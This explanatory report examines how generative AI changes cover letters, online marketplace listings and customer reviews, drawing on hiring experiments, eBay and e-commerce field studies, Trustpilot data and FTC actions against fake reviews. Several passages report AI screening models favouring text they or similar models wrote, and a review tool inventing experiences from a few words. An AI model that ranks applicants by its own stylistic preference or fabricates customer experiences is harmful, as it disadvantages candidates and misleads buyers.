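If AI can now write a convincing paragraph on motivation, employers are probably worse off than the 2024 experiment suggests. Recruiters in that experiment gave a lot of weight to motivation, which ChatGPT did not reliably improve, so their interview decisions still rested partly on what the students themselves had to say. Better AI writing about motivation would help individual applicants but remove one of the last differences between them. So far, the evidence that AI has improved in this way is anecdotal.

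Surveys by companies with a commercial interest don't establish whether AI helps applicants get job offers. ZipRecruiter's *AI-Powered Job Seekers Are Twice as Likely to Land an Offer*, based on the job site's own survey in early 2026, compares people who chose to use AI with people who didn't. In the same survey, 92% of people with graduate degrees used AI in their job search, compared with 60% of those who had only finished high school. Better-educated people might well have received more offers without it.

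### When software reads the letters

AI models are increasingly the first to read applications. IO+'s *AI improves cover letters, not hiring chances* mentions a survey of about 1,000 American hiring managers, nearly all of whom use AI somewhere in the selection process. In the 2024 experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues also had ChatGPT grade the students' letters, and it consistently gave higher scores to the ones it had helped write, without being told which they were.

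Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, measured this preference with 2,245 résumés written by people before AI tools became common. They had each AI model write a new summary for the top of each résumé, based on the rest of it. The same model then saw the two summaries, without the rest of the résumé, and picked the stronger one. After adjustment for features such as length and tone, the five larger models preferred their own summaries by 67 to 82 percentage points. For GPT-4o, at the top of that range, this means choosing its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one 9%. The three models that the researchers compared with human judges kept choosing their own summaries even where the judges thought the human version was better.

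GPT-4o chose summaries by DeepSeek-V3 more often than its own. A general preference for AI prose seems to explain at least part of the result.

Both summaries in each pair describe the same person, so the preference doesn't reflect ability. To measure its effect on who gets an interview, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists of four from ten résumés, half with human summaries and half with summaries by the screening model. Depending on the occupation, the model was 23–60% more likely to shortlist a résumé with its own summary. The gap was widest in fields such as sales and accounting.

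Telling the models to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text reduced GPT-4o's preference for AI text from 82 points to 61. Having GPT-4o vote alongside two small models with little or no such preference reduced the preference to 30. But a less biased panel isn't necessarily better at finding good applicants, since choosing at random would also eliminate the preference.

If every applicant used AI, the preference for AI over human text would no longer matter, but which AI they used still might. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more recent models. Eleven models each wrote letters for ten jobs, with 50 candidates per job, for a total of 5,500 letters. Nine of the models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10 on the letter, the CV or both.

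When the screening models were given only the letters, those written by Gemini 3.5 Flash did best, scoring an average of 0.45 points above the typical letter for the same candidate. The largest advantage for any writing tool was only 0.12 points when the models also had the CV. The CV supplied most of what they needed to rank the candidates, and the choice of writing tool mattered little.

A minor influence can still change the outcome for candidates near the cutoff. For each job, Pagan and colleagues took the 25 candidates whose CVs the screening model ranked highest and gave them letters written by the least favoured model, a small one that runs on a laptop. The other 25 got letters written by one of the most favoured models. About two of the top 25 lost their places because of this difference. Another two or so would have lost their places even if everyone had used the same tool, because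 adding a letter changes some scores.

This was the worst combination the researchers found, and few applicants are likely to face it. Someone without a subscription is more likely to use a free chatbot than to install a small model. The candidates had also never applied for these jobs, and the "best" were only those whose CVs suited the job description, so nobody knows which of them would have done the work well.

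When the study's screening models saw only the letter, similarity to the job advert raised scores nearly three times as much as ease of reading, the next most rewarded feature. This similarity is close to what researchers measured as tailoring on Freelancer.com, where tailoring stopped predicting good work once a tool could produce it in one click. An employer who uses such a screener gives weight to the quality that AI has made easiest to fake. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment software, warns of a feedback loop in which screeners prefer AI text. Applicants would then have a reason to use AI even if the resulting text gave a human reader no information.

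### More applications for every job

Cheap letters also let people apply for more jobs. Most of the current figures come from companies that sell hiring software or run job sites:

- Workday, which sells software for managing staff, reported in October 2026 that the median filled job attracted 69 applicants, up from 58 a year earlier. The increase was 40% in technology and media. This is according to Past the Bots' *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)* (2026), the blog of a company that sells help with résumés.
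- LinkedIn's chief executive, Dan Shapero, says that jobseekers are sending 30% more applications than before the pandemic, as reported by Burleigh (2026), in *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*.
- LinkedIn had earlier reported a rise of 45% in a single year, a figure from June 2025 that Cui and colleagues cite.

The two LinkedIn figures are hard to reconcile unless one is for all applications and the other is for applications per person, or volumes have since fallen. None of the figures shows that AI caused the growth, because a shortage of jobs would also bring more applicants to each one. The best count is still Galdin and Silbert's from Freelancer.com, where applications per job more than doubled after ChatGPT's release. That is also a before-and-after comparison, but the researchers had no commercial interest in the result.

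Extra applications make hiring harder even if each letter is as informative as before. Suppose 10 of 58 applicants can do a job, and an employer reading their letters shortlists 80% of those 10 and 30% of the others. The shortlist then has about 22 people, of whom 8, or 36%, can do the job. If 11 more people apply who can't do it, the shortlist grows to about 26 and the share falls to 31%. To restore the share to 36%, the employer would have to shortlist only 24% of the unsuitable applicants, which means reading more letters and judging them more accurately.

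## Listings in online marketplaces

Unlike a cover letter, which describes its sender, a listing describes a thing, and people other than the seller may know the facts about it. The manufacturer of a new kettle, for example, knows its capacity, wattage and weight. These are the same for every kettle of that model, so software can fill them in from a catalogue. *JD Oxygen AI Item Center (Oxygen AIIC) V1* (2026) describes such a system at JD.com, a large Chinese online retailer. The system fills in more than 80% of an item's core attributes during listing, and the paper reports a 37% fall in item information quality problems. Buyers lose little when software fills in these details, because someone selling a new kettle has hardly any private information about it.

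Sellers often know things about an item that buyers can't learn from its specifications or photos. A used kettle has the same capacity and wattage as a new one of the same model, but only its owner knows whether the lid still closes. Photos of a holiday flat show the sofa but not the noise from the bar downstairs. An AI tool can add a page of correct catalogue facts to the kettle's listing without saying whether the lid closes.

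### What photos and words did for used-car prices

Used cars were Akerlof's example of a market that hidden quality could destroy, yet by the late 2000s Americans were buying about 36,000 vehicles a month on eBay Motors, an auction site, usually from sellers in other states. Lewis (2011), in *Asymmetric Information, Adverse Selection and Online Disclosure*, argued that this trade was possible partly because of what sellers chose to show on the auction page. The page worked as a contract to deliver the car it described. eBay kept a copy for at least 20 days after the sale, a serious misstatement counted as fraud, and most buyers collected the car in person and could check it before paying.

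In a 2009 working paper, Lewis analysed 82,538 car auction listings. The average car was nearly 16 years old and had 17 photos. A tenth photo was associated with a price about 1.75%, or $190, higher, although the printed regression implies a difference nearer 1.5%. The link was stronger for older cars, whose condition varies more. "Price" here usually means the highest bid, since only 28% of the auctions ended in a sale.

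Lewis also searched the descriptions for particular words. The table compares cars whose pages used a word with otherwise similar cars whose pages didn't, with the study's logarithmic estimates converted into percentages.

| Word on the page | Share of listings | Difference in price |
|---|---|---|
| "Garage kept" | 3.6% | +18% |
| "Receipt" | 3.1% | +14% |
| "Service" | 24.8% | −5% |
| "Dent" | 9.4% | −5% |
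| "Rust" | 13.1% | −12% |
| "Broken" | 2.7% | −13% |

The word count is crude. It treats "rust free" as a mention of rust, so it probably understates how much rust lowered prices. It also treats "full service history" and "needs a service" the same, which may be why "service" goes with a lower price. The words alone may not have moved the bids, because bidders could also see rust in the photos or ask the seller about it. Still, the pages clearly contained information about individual cars, and many sellers mentioned faults that made their cars worth less.

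During the study, some dealers switched from eBay's basic listing software to professional packages that made uploading photos quicker, and then posted about ten more photos per car. Lewis used these switches to separate the effect of photos from that of the car's quality, and estimated that each extra photo raised the price by about 0.8%. The estimate assumes that dealers didn't switch just when they had better cars to sell, and that a more polished page didn't raise bids by itself. The cars' mileage, age and type showed no clear change after a switch, which supports the first assumption.

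### Cheaper proof and cheaper prose

An example from the working paper shows why the cost of disclosure matters. Three types of car are equally common:

| | Worth to its owner | Worth to a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Good car | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| Middling car | $1,500 | $1,800 |
| Lemon | $1,000 | $1,100 |

Suppose one owner has a good car to sell, another a middling car and a third a lemon. Buyers compete, so each car sells for whatever they think it is worth. If nobody can prove quality, only the lemon sells, as in Akerlof's account. If proof is free, all three cars sell. If proof costs $400 in time and trouble, the owner of the good car still sells and has $2,100 left after that cost. The owner of the middling car would have only $1,400 left. Without proof, buyers could not tell the middling car from a lemon and would pay $1,450. Both amounts are less than the car is worth to its owner, who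 keeps it.

If better software cuts the cost of proof to $200, the owner of the middling car nets $1,600 and sells. The dealers' listing packages seem to have helped in this way, since they made it easier to show photos of the actual car. An AI tool that writes an equally good description for all three cars cuts the cost of a description but leaves the cost of proof at $400, so the owner of the middling car still doesn't sell.

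Such a tool may also hide a seller's failure to disclose, which buyers would otherwise take as bad news. In an appendix, Lewis shows that as the cost of disclosure falls, the sellers who still disclose nothing are increasingly those with lemons. But if a tool fills every empty page with engine specifications, buyers have to notice that a full page contains no information specific to the car being sold.

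### From a photo to a finished listing

eBay's own tool shows what sellers typically give the AI. Digital Commerce 360, a trade publication, interviewed Xiaodi Zhang, eBay's vice president of seller experience, in 2023. The first version wrote a description from details the seller had entered, such as category, condition, colour and brand. eBay was also developing a version that would start from a photo and fill in the category, title and description.

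Zhang said the tool was for people who don't know how to begin, such as someone wondering how to describe a dress they bought last year and never wore. A buyer would like to know both when the dress was bought and that it was never worn. The seller could post those details in their own words, but a tool that receives only "dress, blue, medium" and a brand name can't include them.

Suppose someone is selling a used camera. The shutter sticks in cold weather, the owner once dropped the camera, and a shop has since repaired the lens. Each step from photo to listing can lose some of this:

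1. **The photo.** It shows scuffs on the body if the seller chooses the right angle, but not the sticking shutter. In 2023 eBay was also testing a tool that replaces the background of a photo with plain white. This makes the item easier to see, but it would also remove the damp shed behind a bicycle that had spent every winter outdoors.
2. **The category and attributes.** The software identifies the model and fills in fields such as brand and colour. A form built for all cameras is unlikely to have a field for being dropped. "Used" covers a camera with a sticking shutter as well as one without.
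3. **The description.** The AI turns the fields into sentences and can add what it knows about the model, such as the weight and the number of pixels. Zhang said that eBay's tool tended to add adjectives and could be "a little flowery".
4. **The seller's check.** The owner now has a finished text in which nothing looks wrong. It is easier to spot a wrong colour than to notice that the text doesn't mention the shutter.

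About 30% of the sellers who saw eBay's AI description tool in 2023 used it, and 95% of those accepted at least part of the text. These figures don't show how many sellers added something of their own. eBay didn't tell buyers which descriptions involved AI, reasoning that the seller had edited and approved the listing.

Newer systems infer more from the picture. *Bridging Modality Gaps in e-Commerce Products via Vision-Language Alignment* reports that its system, OPAL, picks up subtle product traits and even "seller intent" from images. However, a system can infer from a photo only what sellers of such an item usually want to say.

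In an undated notice to Australian sellers, eBay warns that its AI description tool "doesn't always get it right" and that sellers are responsible for accuracy. eBay also says two sellers are extremely unlikely to get identical descriptions, because the tool writes a new one each time from the information in the listing. But if the descriptions of two cameras are based on the same few fields, buyers still can't tell from them which camera has a bad shutter, even when the wording differs.

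A seller can still type "shutter sticks in the cold" into the tool or add it afterwards. As in the bicycle example, even a tool that leaves out most faults can help buyers if few sellers would have mentioned them without it.

### AI descriptions in a large online shop

The best evidence on AI product descriptions concerns new goods. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven field experiments on one of the world's largest cross-border shopping platforms. Two of its authors had been consultants for the company and a third worked there. One experiment covered about 45,000 products that the platform sold itself. Most came from Chinese suppliers, who tend to put product information into pictures with a little Chinese text. As a result, nearly half of the products the platform sold itself had little or no written description.

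The experiment ran for one week per language in December 2023 and included shoppers who opened these products' pages in English, Spanish, French, Portuguese or Korean. The platform randomly chose half of the 4.8 million shoppers to see an AI-written description above the original one. The others saw only the original, if there was one. Everything else, including the price, stayed the same.

| | Change with AI descriptions | Margin of error |
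|---|---|---|
| Orders | +1.1% | ±1.0 |
| Spending | +2.1% | ±1.6 |
| Share of orders returned | −3.9% | ±2.8 |
| Share of ratings with four or five stars | −0.4% | ±0.7 |
| Spending where the original had under 50 words | +6.5% | ±5.5 |
| Spending where the original had over 50 words | 0.0% | about ±4 |

The last two rows, which cover only the English pages, suggest that AI text helps most where there was little text before. That is plausible, but the evidence for a difference is weaker than it looks. The gap between the two rows narrowly misses significance at the 5% level. The share of shoppers who bought something rose by 2.4% for products with short descriptions and by 1.6% for those with long ones, and that difference could easily be chance.

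Higher sales don't show that shoppers were better informed. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate the effect of information from the effect of persuasion. Spending rose more among less experienced shoppers, who may need information more but may also be easier to persuade.

Another of the experiments shows that clicks can be a poor guide to how informative a title is. An AI model rewrote the titles of products that the platform advertised on Google. One original title for sunglasses began with the year and "New Arrival". The AI left these out and added that the frame was polycarbonate, which arguably made the title more informative. Across the experiment, though, ads with AI titles got 7.7% fewer views and 10.3% fewer clicks. Fang and colleagues suspect that the AI had removed popular keywords, or that Google's system ranked AI titles lower.

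The fall in returns is better evidence that the descriptions informed people, because shoppers who know what they are getting should be disappointed less often. Fang and colleagues followed each purchase for a year, but some disappointed buyers probably kept their items because returning a cheap item from abroad may be too much trouble. Returns also fell by 11.4% when the platform used AI to write marketing notifications, short messages meant to bring people into the app. These can hardly contain much detail about a product, so they may have reduced returns by attracting different buyers or drawing them to different products. The descriptions could have done the same.

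The largest gain in sales came from answering shoppers' questions. Shoppers who could ask an AI chatbot about a product before buying spent 16.3% more than those who got an automatic message saying no help was available. The chatbot did about as well as human staff. A chatbot can answer many questions about a new kettle from the catalogue, but a buyer has to ask the owner of a used kettle whether it leaks.

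These experiments are good evidence that filling gaps in the descriptions of standard products raises sales a little without more returns or worse ratings. They provide almost no evidence about used goods. The platform was the seller, so no owner had a reason to leave out a fault. It also had many units of most products, and somebody had already recorded most of the missing facts, often in a picture.

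### How a loss of information would show up

Neither these experiments nor the published figures from eBay and the Chinese second-hand site Xianyu measure how many facts about an item's condition are lost when a tool writes the listing. *Visual sources and information usefulness in the second-hand market* (Cao, Yaacob and Chong, 2026) comes closer to used goods, with an experiment (n = 660) that used simulated Xianyu pages for iPhones, with photos from users, firms or both. But it measured how useful people thought the information was, not whether they judged a phone's condition correctly.

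A marketplace could run a better test with records it already has. eBay first offered its description tool to a random 5% of sellers in May 2023, so it could compare how often buyers from those sellers and buyers from other sellers complained that an item was not as described. Suppose buyers normally complain about 3% of sales, and about 4% when the seller uses AI text. If about 28% of the sellers who see the tool use its text, as eBay's figures imply, the complaint rate for the whole group would rise only to about 3.3%. Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 60,000 sales in each group, a small number for a marketplace with more than a billion listings.

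Complaints would reveal invented facts more readily than omitted ones. A buyer whose camera arrives with a sticking shutter has a strong case if the listing said "works perfectly", but a weaker one if it gave only the weight and pixel count. If AI text replaced false claims with vague ones, complaints might fall even though buyers learned less.

Prices would be a better guide to omissions. Researchers could have someone inspect a sample of items after the sale and check how closely prices followed their condition. If listings hide faults and buyers know it, good and bad items should sell for similar amounts. With the figures from the earlier bicycle example, the average price gap between sound bicycles and those with worn gears would shrink from $60 to $10 when a photo tool wrote the listings. The gap would also shrink if buyers didn't realise that listings had changed, but in that case it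 would be because they overpaid for the bad items.

### Photos of goods the seller doesn't have

The discussion so far concerns sellers who use AI to save time. Others use it to lie, and reminding them to mention faults won't help. Sellers also lied about goods online before they had AI. Lewis cites a 2006 study by Jin and Kato, which concluded that sellers' claims about the quality of baseball cards on eBay were often untrue. AI now lets sellers fake the photos that buyers check such claims against.

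In *What you see is (not) what you get*, the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback reports finding 16 accounts on Vinted, a marketplace for second-hand clothes, whose photos appeared to be AI-generated. Nearly all the accounts gave a location in France. The pictures had oddly uniform light and colour. Some imitated mirror selfies, but the Apple logo on the phone wasn't reversed, as it would be in a real mirror. Four of the accounts claimed to belong to a brother and sister.

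The clothes closely resembled new ones from Shein and Temu, two retailers of very cheap fashion, but cost about two to five times as much. Buyers complained that the fabric and cut didn't match the pictures, and some said the labels had been removed. Science Feedback concluded that the accounts were probably ordering new clothes from a manufacturer and passing them off as second-hand. Its staff found the accounts by scrolling through Vinted's recommendations, so the investigation can't show how common the practice is. The detection software that flagged several of the images makes mistakes, but the evidence from the matching products and buyers' reviews doesn't depend on it.

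Threatening to refund buyers may not stop this. Suppose a seller pays $10 for each blouse and sells it for $20. Even if refunded blouses can't be resold, the seller makes a profit, before postage and fees, as long as fewer than half of buyers get refunds. At $50, five times what the seller paid, the seller makes a profit as long as fewer than 80% do. Removing the account would cost the seller more, but when Science Feedback reported a few listings, Vinted hid only one, which later reappeared and sold. Another sold within two days.

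Buyers have even less protection when they buy through social media. Rahman and Sultana (2026), in *Bonik Somiti*, surveyed 124 people who trade this way in Bangladesh, including 87 buyers. Of the buyers, 38 said that sellers had used edited images, filters or overlays to hide defects or add false brand logos, and 45 had met sellers who refused to take back disappointing goods. In separate interviews, seven buyers described deception with AI-generated content. One had ordered a piece of framed calligraphy that looked much worse than its picture, and offered to pay more for the one shown. The seller admitted that the picture was AI-generated and that they had no artist who could make it.

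The researchers recruited people partly through their own contacts and groups of buyers and sellers, so these counts don't measure how common such fraud is in Bangladesh. Four sellers in the study also said buyers had sent them fake payment receipts that they believed were made with AI.

Photos are less reliable for telling honest sellers from dishonest ones if anyone can generate them. On eBay Motors, ten more photos of a car were hard to produce without the car, and a buyer who came to collect it could compare it with them. Photos of a $20 blouse can be generated without the blouse, and the buyer doesn't see it until it arrives by post. Some AI images fall between omission and fraud. Science Feedback found a service that turns a product photo into a picture of someone wearing the garment. A seller who owns a second-hand coat could use it simply to make the listing look better, but the picture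 would show an invented fit that the buyer couldn't tell from a real one.

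## Customer reviews written with AI

A buyer who doesn't trust a listing can read earlier customers' reviews. A hotel guest who writes a review usually gains nothing if the next person books. Readers want to know what happened during the stay, such as whether the lift worked or how late the bar downstairs stayed open. They don't much care whether the guest is clever or hard-working, so it does little harm if AI makes a careless writer sound careful. AI becomes a problem when it removes facts about the stay or invents them.

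How likely this is depends on what the AI receives:

| Use of AI | What goes in | What can come out |
|---|---|---|
| A guest polishes a draft | The guest's account and star rating | The account, minus whatever the edit removes |
| A guest has AI write a review from a star rating | How satisfied the guest was, but not why | The level of satisfaction, with typical or invented reasons |
| Someone fabricates a review | A product name and the desired verdict | Nothing about anyone's experience |
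| A platform summarises many reviews | Hundreds of accounts, possibly including fabricated ones | Common themes, and rare ones if the summary keeps them |

### Starting from a draft or from the stars

The TripAdvisor experiment by Ziv and colleagues covers the first two cases. They told the AI to polish reviews into a coherent text "aligned with the star rating", which could lead it to soften a complaint in a five-star review. The ratings included any that guests gave for things like cleanliness and service.

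| | Guests' own reviews | Polished by AI | Generated from ratings and details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 188 | 265 | 201 |
| Different words used across all reviews | 193,493 | 103,269 | 18,299 |
| Main emotions found, out of 28 | 22 | 14 | 9 |

AI polishing made reviews 41% longer, although the guests had supplied no more facts about their stays. It also nearly halved the vocabulary. Some of that drop must come from corrected spelling, since every misspelling counts as a different word, but spelling can't explain why the generated reviews had less than a fifth of the polished reviews' vocabulary. Both the polished and the generated reviews were slightly more positive than the originals.

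Ziv and colleagues trained recommendation programs on these texts. The programs predicted star ratings nearly as well from AI reviews as from guests' own reviews. Picking a hotel for a particular guest proved harder. To test this, a program ranked 100 hotels, one of which the guest had given five stars. It scored 1 for ranking that hotel first, 1/2 for second, and so on down to 1/10 for tenth, and nothing below that. Random guessing would score about 0.03 on average.

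| Reviews used in training | Average ranking score | Share of the ranking gain kept | Share of the gain in predicting stars kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.061 | – | – |
| Guests' own | 0.078 | 100% | 100% |
| Polished by AI | 0.067 | 35% | 89% |
| Generated from ratings and details | 0.063 | 12% | 73% |

With either kind of AI text, the ranking was not significantly better than with no reviews. One plausible reason is that a program can predict star ratings fairly well from how generous each guest is and how good each hotel is, but choosing a hotel for someone requires information about what that person cares about. However, a program trained on guests' own reviews still scored 0.077 when the researchers gave it generated reviews. Either those reviews kept the relevant information, or the program by then relied mostly on what it had learned about each guest and hotel.

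The researchers also had the AI write reviews from ratings in an encouraging, constructive or critical tone. For the critical tone, the AI had to emphasise where the stay had disappointed, even though a rating of three for service doesn't show what went wrong. The program predicted stars more accurately from reviews in all three tones than from neutral ones, and the encouraging tone did almost as well as polishing. Since the tone added no information about the guest, it must have made the existing information easier for the program to use. Accurate predictions therefore don't show that a review is true, because even an invented complaint about slow check-in can help a program recognise an unhappy guest.

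A single star rating contains very little information. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) reports that on Trustpilot, a site where customers review businesses, 72% of ratings have five stars and 15% have one. A rating there therefore carries about 1.3 bits on average, slightly more than the answer to one yes-or-no question. An AI given only the rating can write a 200-word review, but the review can't tell readers more about that customer's experience than the rating does.

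### Reviews of things that never happened

Giving the AI a few words along with the rating doesn't help much. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, gave examples from the writing service Rytr in its complaint *In the Matter of Rytr LLC*. One user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo". Rytr wrote a review in the voice of a delighted dog owner whose pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. Another user asked for a review of a local roofing company and mentioned calling it for an inspection. Rytr wrote as a roofer by trade who had used the company for over two years.

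If a review of a dog shampoo is written with AI, details about how the dog's coat improved are not evidence that anyone used the shampoo, because someone who has never owned a dog would get the same kind of text from the AI. The coat may still have improved, and a real customer could have typed the same words.

Readers can't easily tell AI-written reviews from real ones. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked people to distinguish real product reviews from AI-written fakes. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed, and AI models did no better. People were too suspicious of praise and especially likely to believe fake complaints. The AI models tended to classify most reviews as real.

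Believing fake complaints can be costly, because complaints often tell readers more than praise does. Suppose half of all hotels are good. Guests at good hotels post positive reviews 90% of the time, and guests at bad ones 30% of the time. Now suppose that one review in ten is fake, and that the fakes target good and bad hotels equally. (A British government study that Meng and colleagues cite estimated that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms was probably fake, and that most of the fakes were positive.)

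| | No fakes | 10% fake praise | 10% fake complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the hotel is good after a positive review | 75% | 71% | 75% |
| Chance the hotel is good after a negative review | 13% | 13% | 21% |
| Information in one review | 0.30 bits | 0.25 bits | 0.22 bits |

Fake praise makes positive reviews less informative but doesn't affect negative ones, so a reader who knows that businesses buy praise can still rely on the complaints. Fake complaints make negative reviews less informative too, so the reader can no longer rely on them.

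### Trustpilot after new AI models

Lerman and colleagues found signs that AI may be increasing fake complaints. They studied 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024, focusing on ten dates when OpenAI cut its prices or released a new model, and did not try to identify which reviews AI had written. If cheaper or better AI helps people post fake reviews, the reviews should change just after those dates.

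About 60% of the reviews were verified, meaning Trustpilot had linked them to a confirmed purchase or experience. Unverified reviews would be much easier for a rival business to post, so the researchers compared how the two kinds changed between the week before each date and the week after.

Relative to verified reviews, the share of unverified reviews with one star rose by 0.34 percentage points, or roughly one more in every 300 reviews, and the share with five stars fell by 0.46 points. The release of new AI models accounted for the change, while price cuts alone had no clear effect. Days on which a single company received between 20 and 99 reviews of the same kind, verified or unverified, also became more common after new models came out.

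Researchers suggest that some firms use AI to attack competitors. A business is the obvious suspect when it receives fake praise, but a sudden run of bad reviews could come from any of its rivals. Trustpilot removes about 6% of reviews as fake. It may also catch fake praise more easily than fake complaints, which would leave more of the complaints for researchers to find.

A more innocent explanation is that real customers with a grievance may have used the new models to write complaints they would otherwise not have bothered with, in which case readers gained information. This explanation fits less well with sudden bursts of reviews for one company, or with a reaction within days of a model's release.

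The statistics also don't rule out coincidence. The study's margins of error allow for differences between thousands of companies, but all those companies share the same ten dates. For example, if late Christmas parcels caused a wave of angry unverified reviews after the model release of December 18, 2024, that would look like an effect of AI. Ratings also shifted after several other dates, so a single coincidence can't explain all the shifts. Repeating the analysis on randomly chosen weeks would show how often such shifts occur anyway.

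The study doesn't estimate how many reviews involve AI or measure whether readers found reviews more useful. It found no significant change in the length of reviews or their similarity to one another. These results are weak evidence about how much specific detail reviews contain, because a longer review can contain fewer facts, as the polished hotel reviews show. Comparing one week with the next would also miss a habit of using AI that spreads among ordinary customers over months.

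Lerman and colleagues cite work by Zhao and others that found AI-generated reviews easier to read but less specific than human ones. That result concerns finished reviews, so it doesn't show what would happen if a tool asked guests about their stay before writing. A guest who answers "Could you hear the bar at night?" may supply a fact they wouldn't have thought to include. A platform could test this by offering such questions to randomly chosen guests and counting the checkable facts in their reviews.

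### Why counts of AI reviews are unreliable

Many estimates of how common AI reviews are depend on software that classifies text as human- or AI-written. Suppose a detector recognises 80% of AI reviews and wrongly flags 3% of human ones. If AI wrote 200 out of 10,000 reviews, the detector would flag 160 of those and 294 of the 9,800 human ones. A researcher who counted flags would report 4.5% instead of the true 2%, and nearly two-thirds of the flagged reviews would be human-written.

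A researcher who knows both error rates can correct the count:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

This correction is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If a researcher assumes the rate is 4% when it is really 3%, the corrected estimate falls from 2% to 0.7%. Researchers can measure false alarms using reviews from before ChatGPT, but people's writing habits and the products they review change over time.

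Even a perfect detector of AI wording would group a guest who used AI to correct their grammar with someone who used it to review a hotel they had never visited. Trustpilot's system also looks for suspicious behaviour, such as coordinated posting, which is closer to what readers need to know. Its 6% removal rate can't be used to estimate AI use either, because it includes fakes that people wrote themselves and excludes fakes that the system missed.

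### Readers who suspect a book

Customers also use reviews to warn one another that AI may have written a product. For *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. An AI model scored how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, and flagged 38 reviews (4.4%). These included 13 of the 37 reviews of books about generative AI, and all 13 were of the same three titles. Gardening books came next, with eight flagged reviews out of 141.

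These figures measure how often critical reviewers said they suspected AI, not how many books AI wrote. Two reviewers called books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, "AI-generated", and seem to have meant that they were dull or formulaic. The scoring model also wrongly flagged two of the 38 reviews, which didn't mention AI authorship. Dibia checked only 12 of the 825 unflagged reviews by hand, too few to rule out missed accusations.

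Of the reviewers behind the other 36 accusations, seven gave no evidence, eight pointed to the style of the prose, and seven pointed to shallow content. Others noticed things that a later buyer could check. Three questioned whether the author was a real person, and four pointed to visible AI output such as odd illustrations. One gardener reported that a book contained photos of the wrong plants. That is more useful to a buyer than a general feeling that a machine wrote the book, and it would be worth knowing even if the author was human.

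An average star rating can hide reviewers' suspicions that a book was written with AI. *The ChatGPT Millionaire* averaged 4.1 stars from 4,603 reviews, yet reviewers suspected AI in half of the 18 critical reviews sampled. Dibia found no sign that books with such reviews ranked lower on Amazon's bestseller lists. But the sample included only bestsellers, so it would miss any book whose sales had collapsed because of these accusations.

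### Summaries of many reviews

Few people will read all the reviews of a popular hotel, so a platform can have AI condense them into a paragraph. Readers can learn much more from this summary than from the few reviews they would otherwise have read.

How informative an AI summary of customer reviews is depends partly on how it treats rare complaints. Suppose four of a hotel's 200 reviews mention noise from the bar. Someone who reads ten reviews at random has about a 19% chance of seeing at least one of them. Everyone who reads the summary will learn about the noise if it mentions the four complaints. But if it includes only the most common themes, it will omit them, and readers who trust it may stop looking at individual reviews. A summary that leaves out dates can also hide a new problem, because four complaints from the past month matter more than four spread over five years.

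Polishing a review with AI can remove information before another AI summarises it. If "the bar kept us up until two" has become "the location was lively", the summary may count a complaint as praise. Fabricated reviews can also add a false theme. If thirty of them praise the breakfast, the summary can repeat that praise without showing the repeated phrases or new accounts that might have made readers suspicious.

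### The American rule on fake reviews

In August 2024 the FTC issued a rule that bans fake reviews, the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024). It took effect on October 21 of that year. Among other things, it prohibits businesses from writing, creating or selling reviews that materially misrepresent any of the following:

- that the reviewer exists
- that the reviewer used or had experience with the product, service or business
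- what the reviewer's experience was

The FTC explained that "experience" here means what happened when someone used the product, not their opinion of it. Merely hosting reviews that consumers submitted doesn't count as creating them. The maximum penalty was $51,744 per violation when the FTC issued the rule, though courts can impose much less.

The FTC's rule banning fake reviews applies whether a person or a machine writes the text. NutraIngredients-USA's *FTC announces Final Rule banning fake reviews and testimonials* (2024) gives AI-generated fake reviews as an example of reviews by someone who doesn't exist.

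The FTC brought its case against Rytr separately, under an older, more general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. In its complaint, published in September 2024, the agency alleged that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, including one who had produced over 83,000 for packing and moving services. It argued that a tool that invents material details from almost no input had little or no legitimate use. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the FTC approved an order banning the company from offering any service for generating reviews. Two of the five commissioners dissented.

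A year later, on December 22, 2025, the commission cancelled the ban under a new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who had been one of the dissenters. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives legal reasons and also cites President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directed the agency to review past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC now held that the complaint had not alleged that anyone published the reviews, or that Rytr knew or should have known that customers were using them to deceive people. It also accepted that the tool had a legitimate use in producing "an editable first draft of a review".

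Ferguson argued in his dissent that the case against Rytr would apply equally to makers of pencils and typewriters, since people can also use those to write false advertisements. The comparison works for a tool that corrects a customer's own account. It is weaker for one that adds invented details, such as a shinier coat or two years as a satisfied client, because pencils don't generate claims. Still, a customer can delete an invented detail before posting, and the number of reviews that subscribers generated doesn't show how many they posted or whether those were false.

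The decision left the rule on fake reviews in place. A business that posts invented reviews of itself can still face penalties, whether it writes them with Rytr or by hand, and the FTC was still citing the rule in a 2025 warning letter template.

The position of genuine customers is less clear. The FTC said that no part of the rule makes individual consumers liable for writing honest reviews, even if someone pays them, so a guest who asks AI to tidy up a true account is not liable. But the provisions on what reviews say apply only to businesses, according to the National Law Review. A guest who stayed at the hotel and carelessly posts an AI draft praising a pool they never used would therefore also seem to fall outside the rule, although the review misleads readers in the way the rule is meant to prevent.

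It is also unclear who is responsible when a business supplies the draft. Suppose a hotel emails a guest a link to an AI-written review based on the guest's star rating, and the guest approves it without reading it. The hotel has arguably created a review that misrepresents the guest's experience, but the guest had the chance to correct it. The Rytr decision suggests the FTC might treat the review as an editable first draft, but that decision concerned a general writing service and a different legal provision. A review site that drafts text for its users would face a similar question, because the hosting exception covers displaying what consumers have submitted and doesn't mention writing it for them.

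## How buyers and platforms respond

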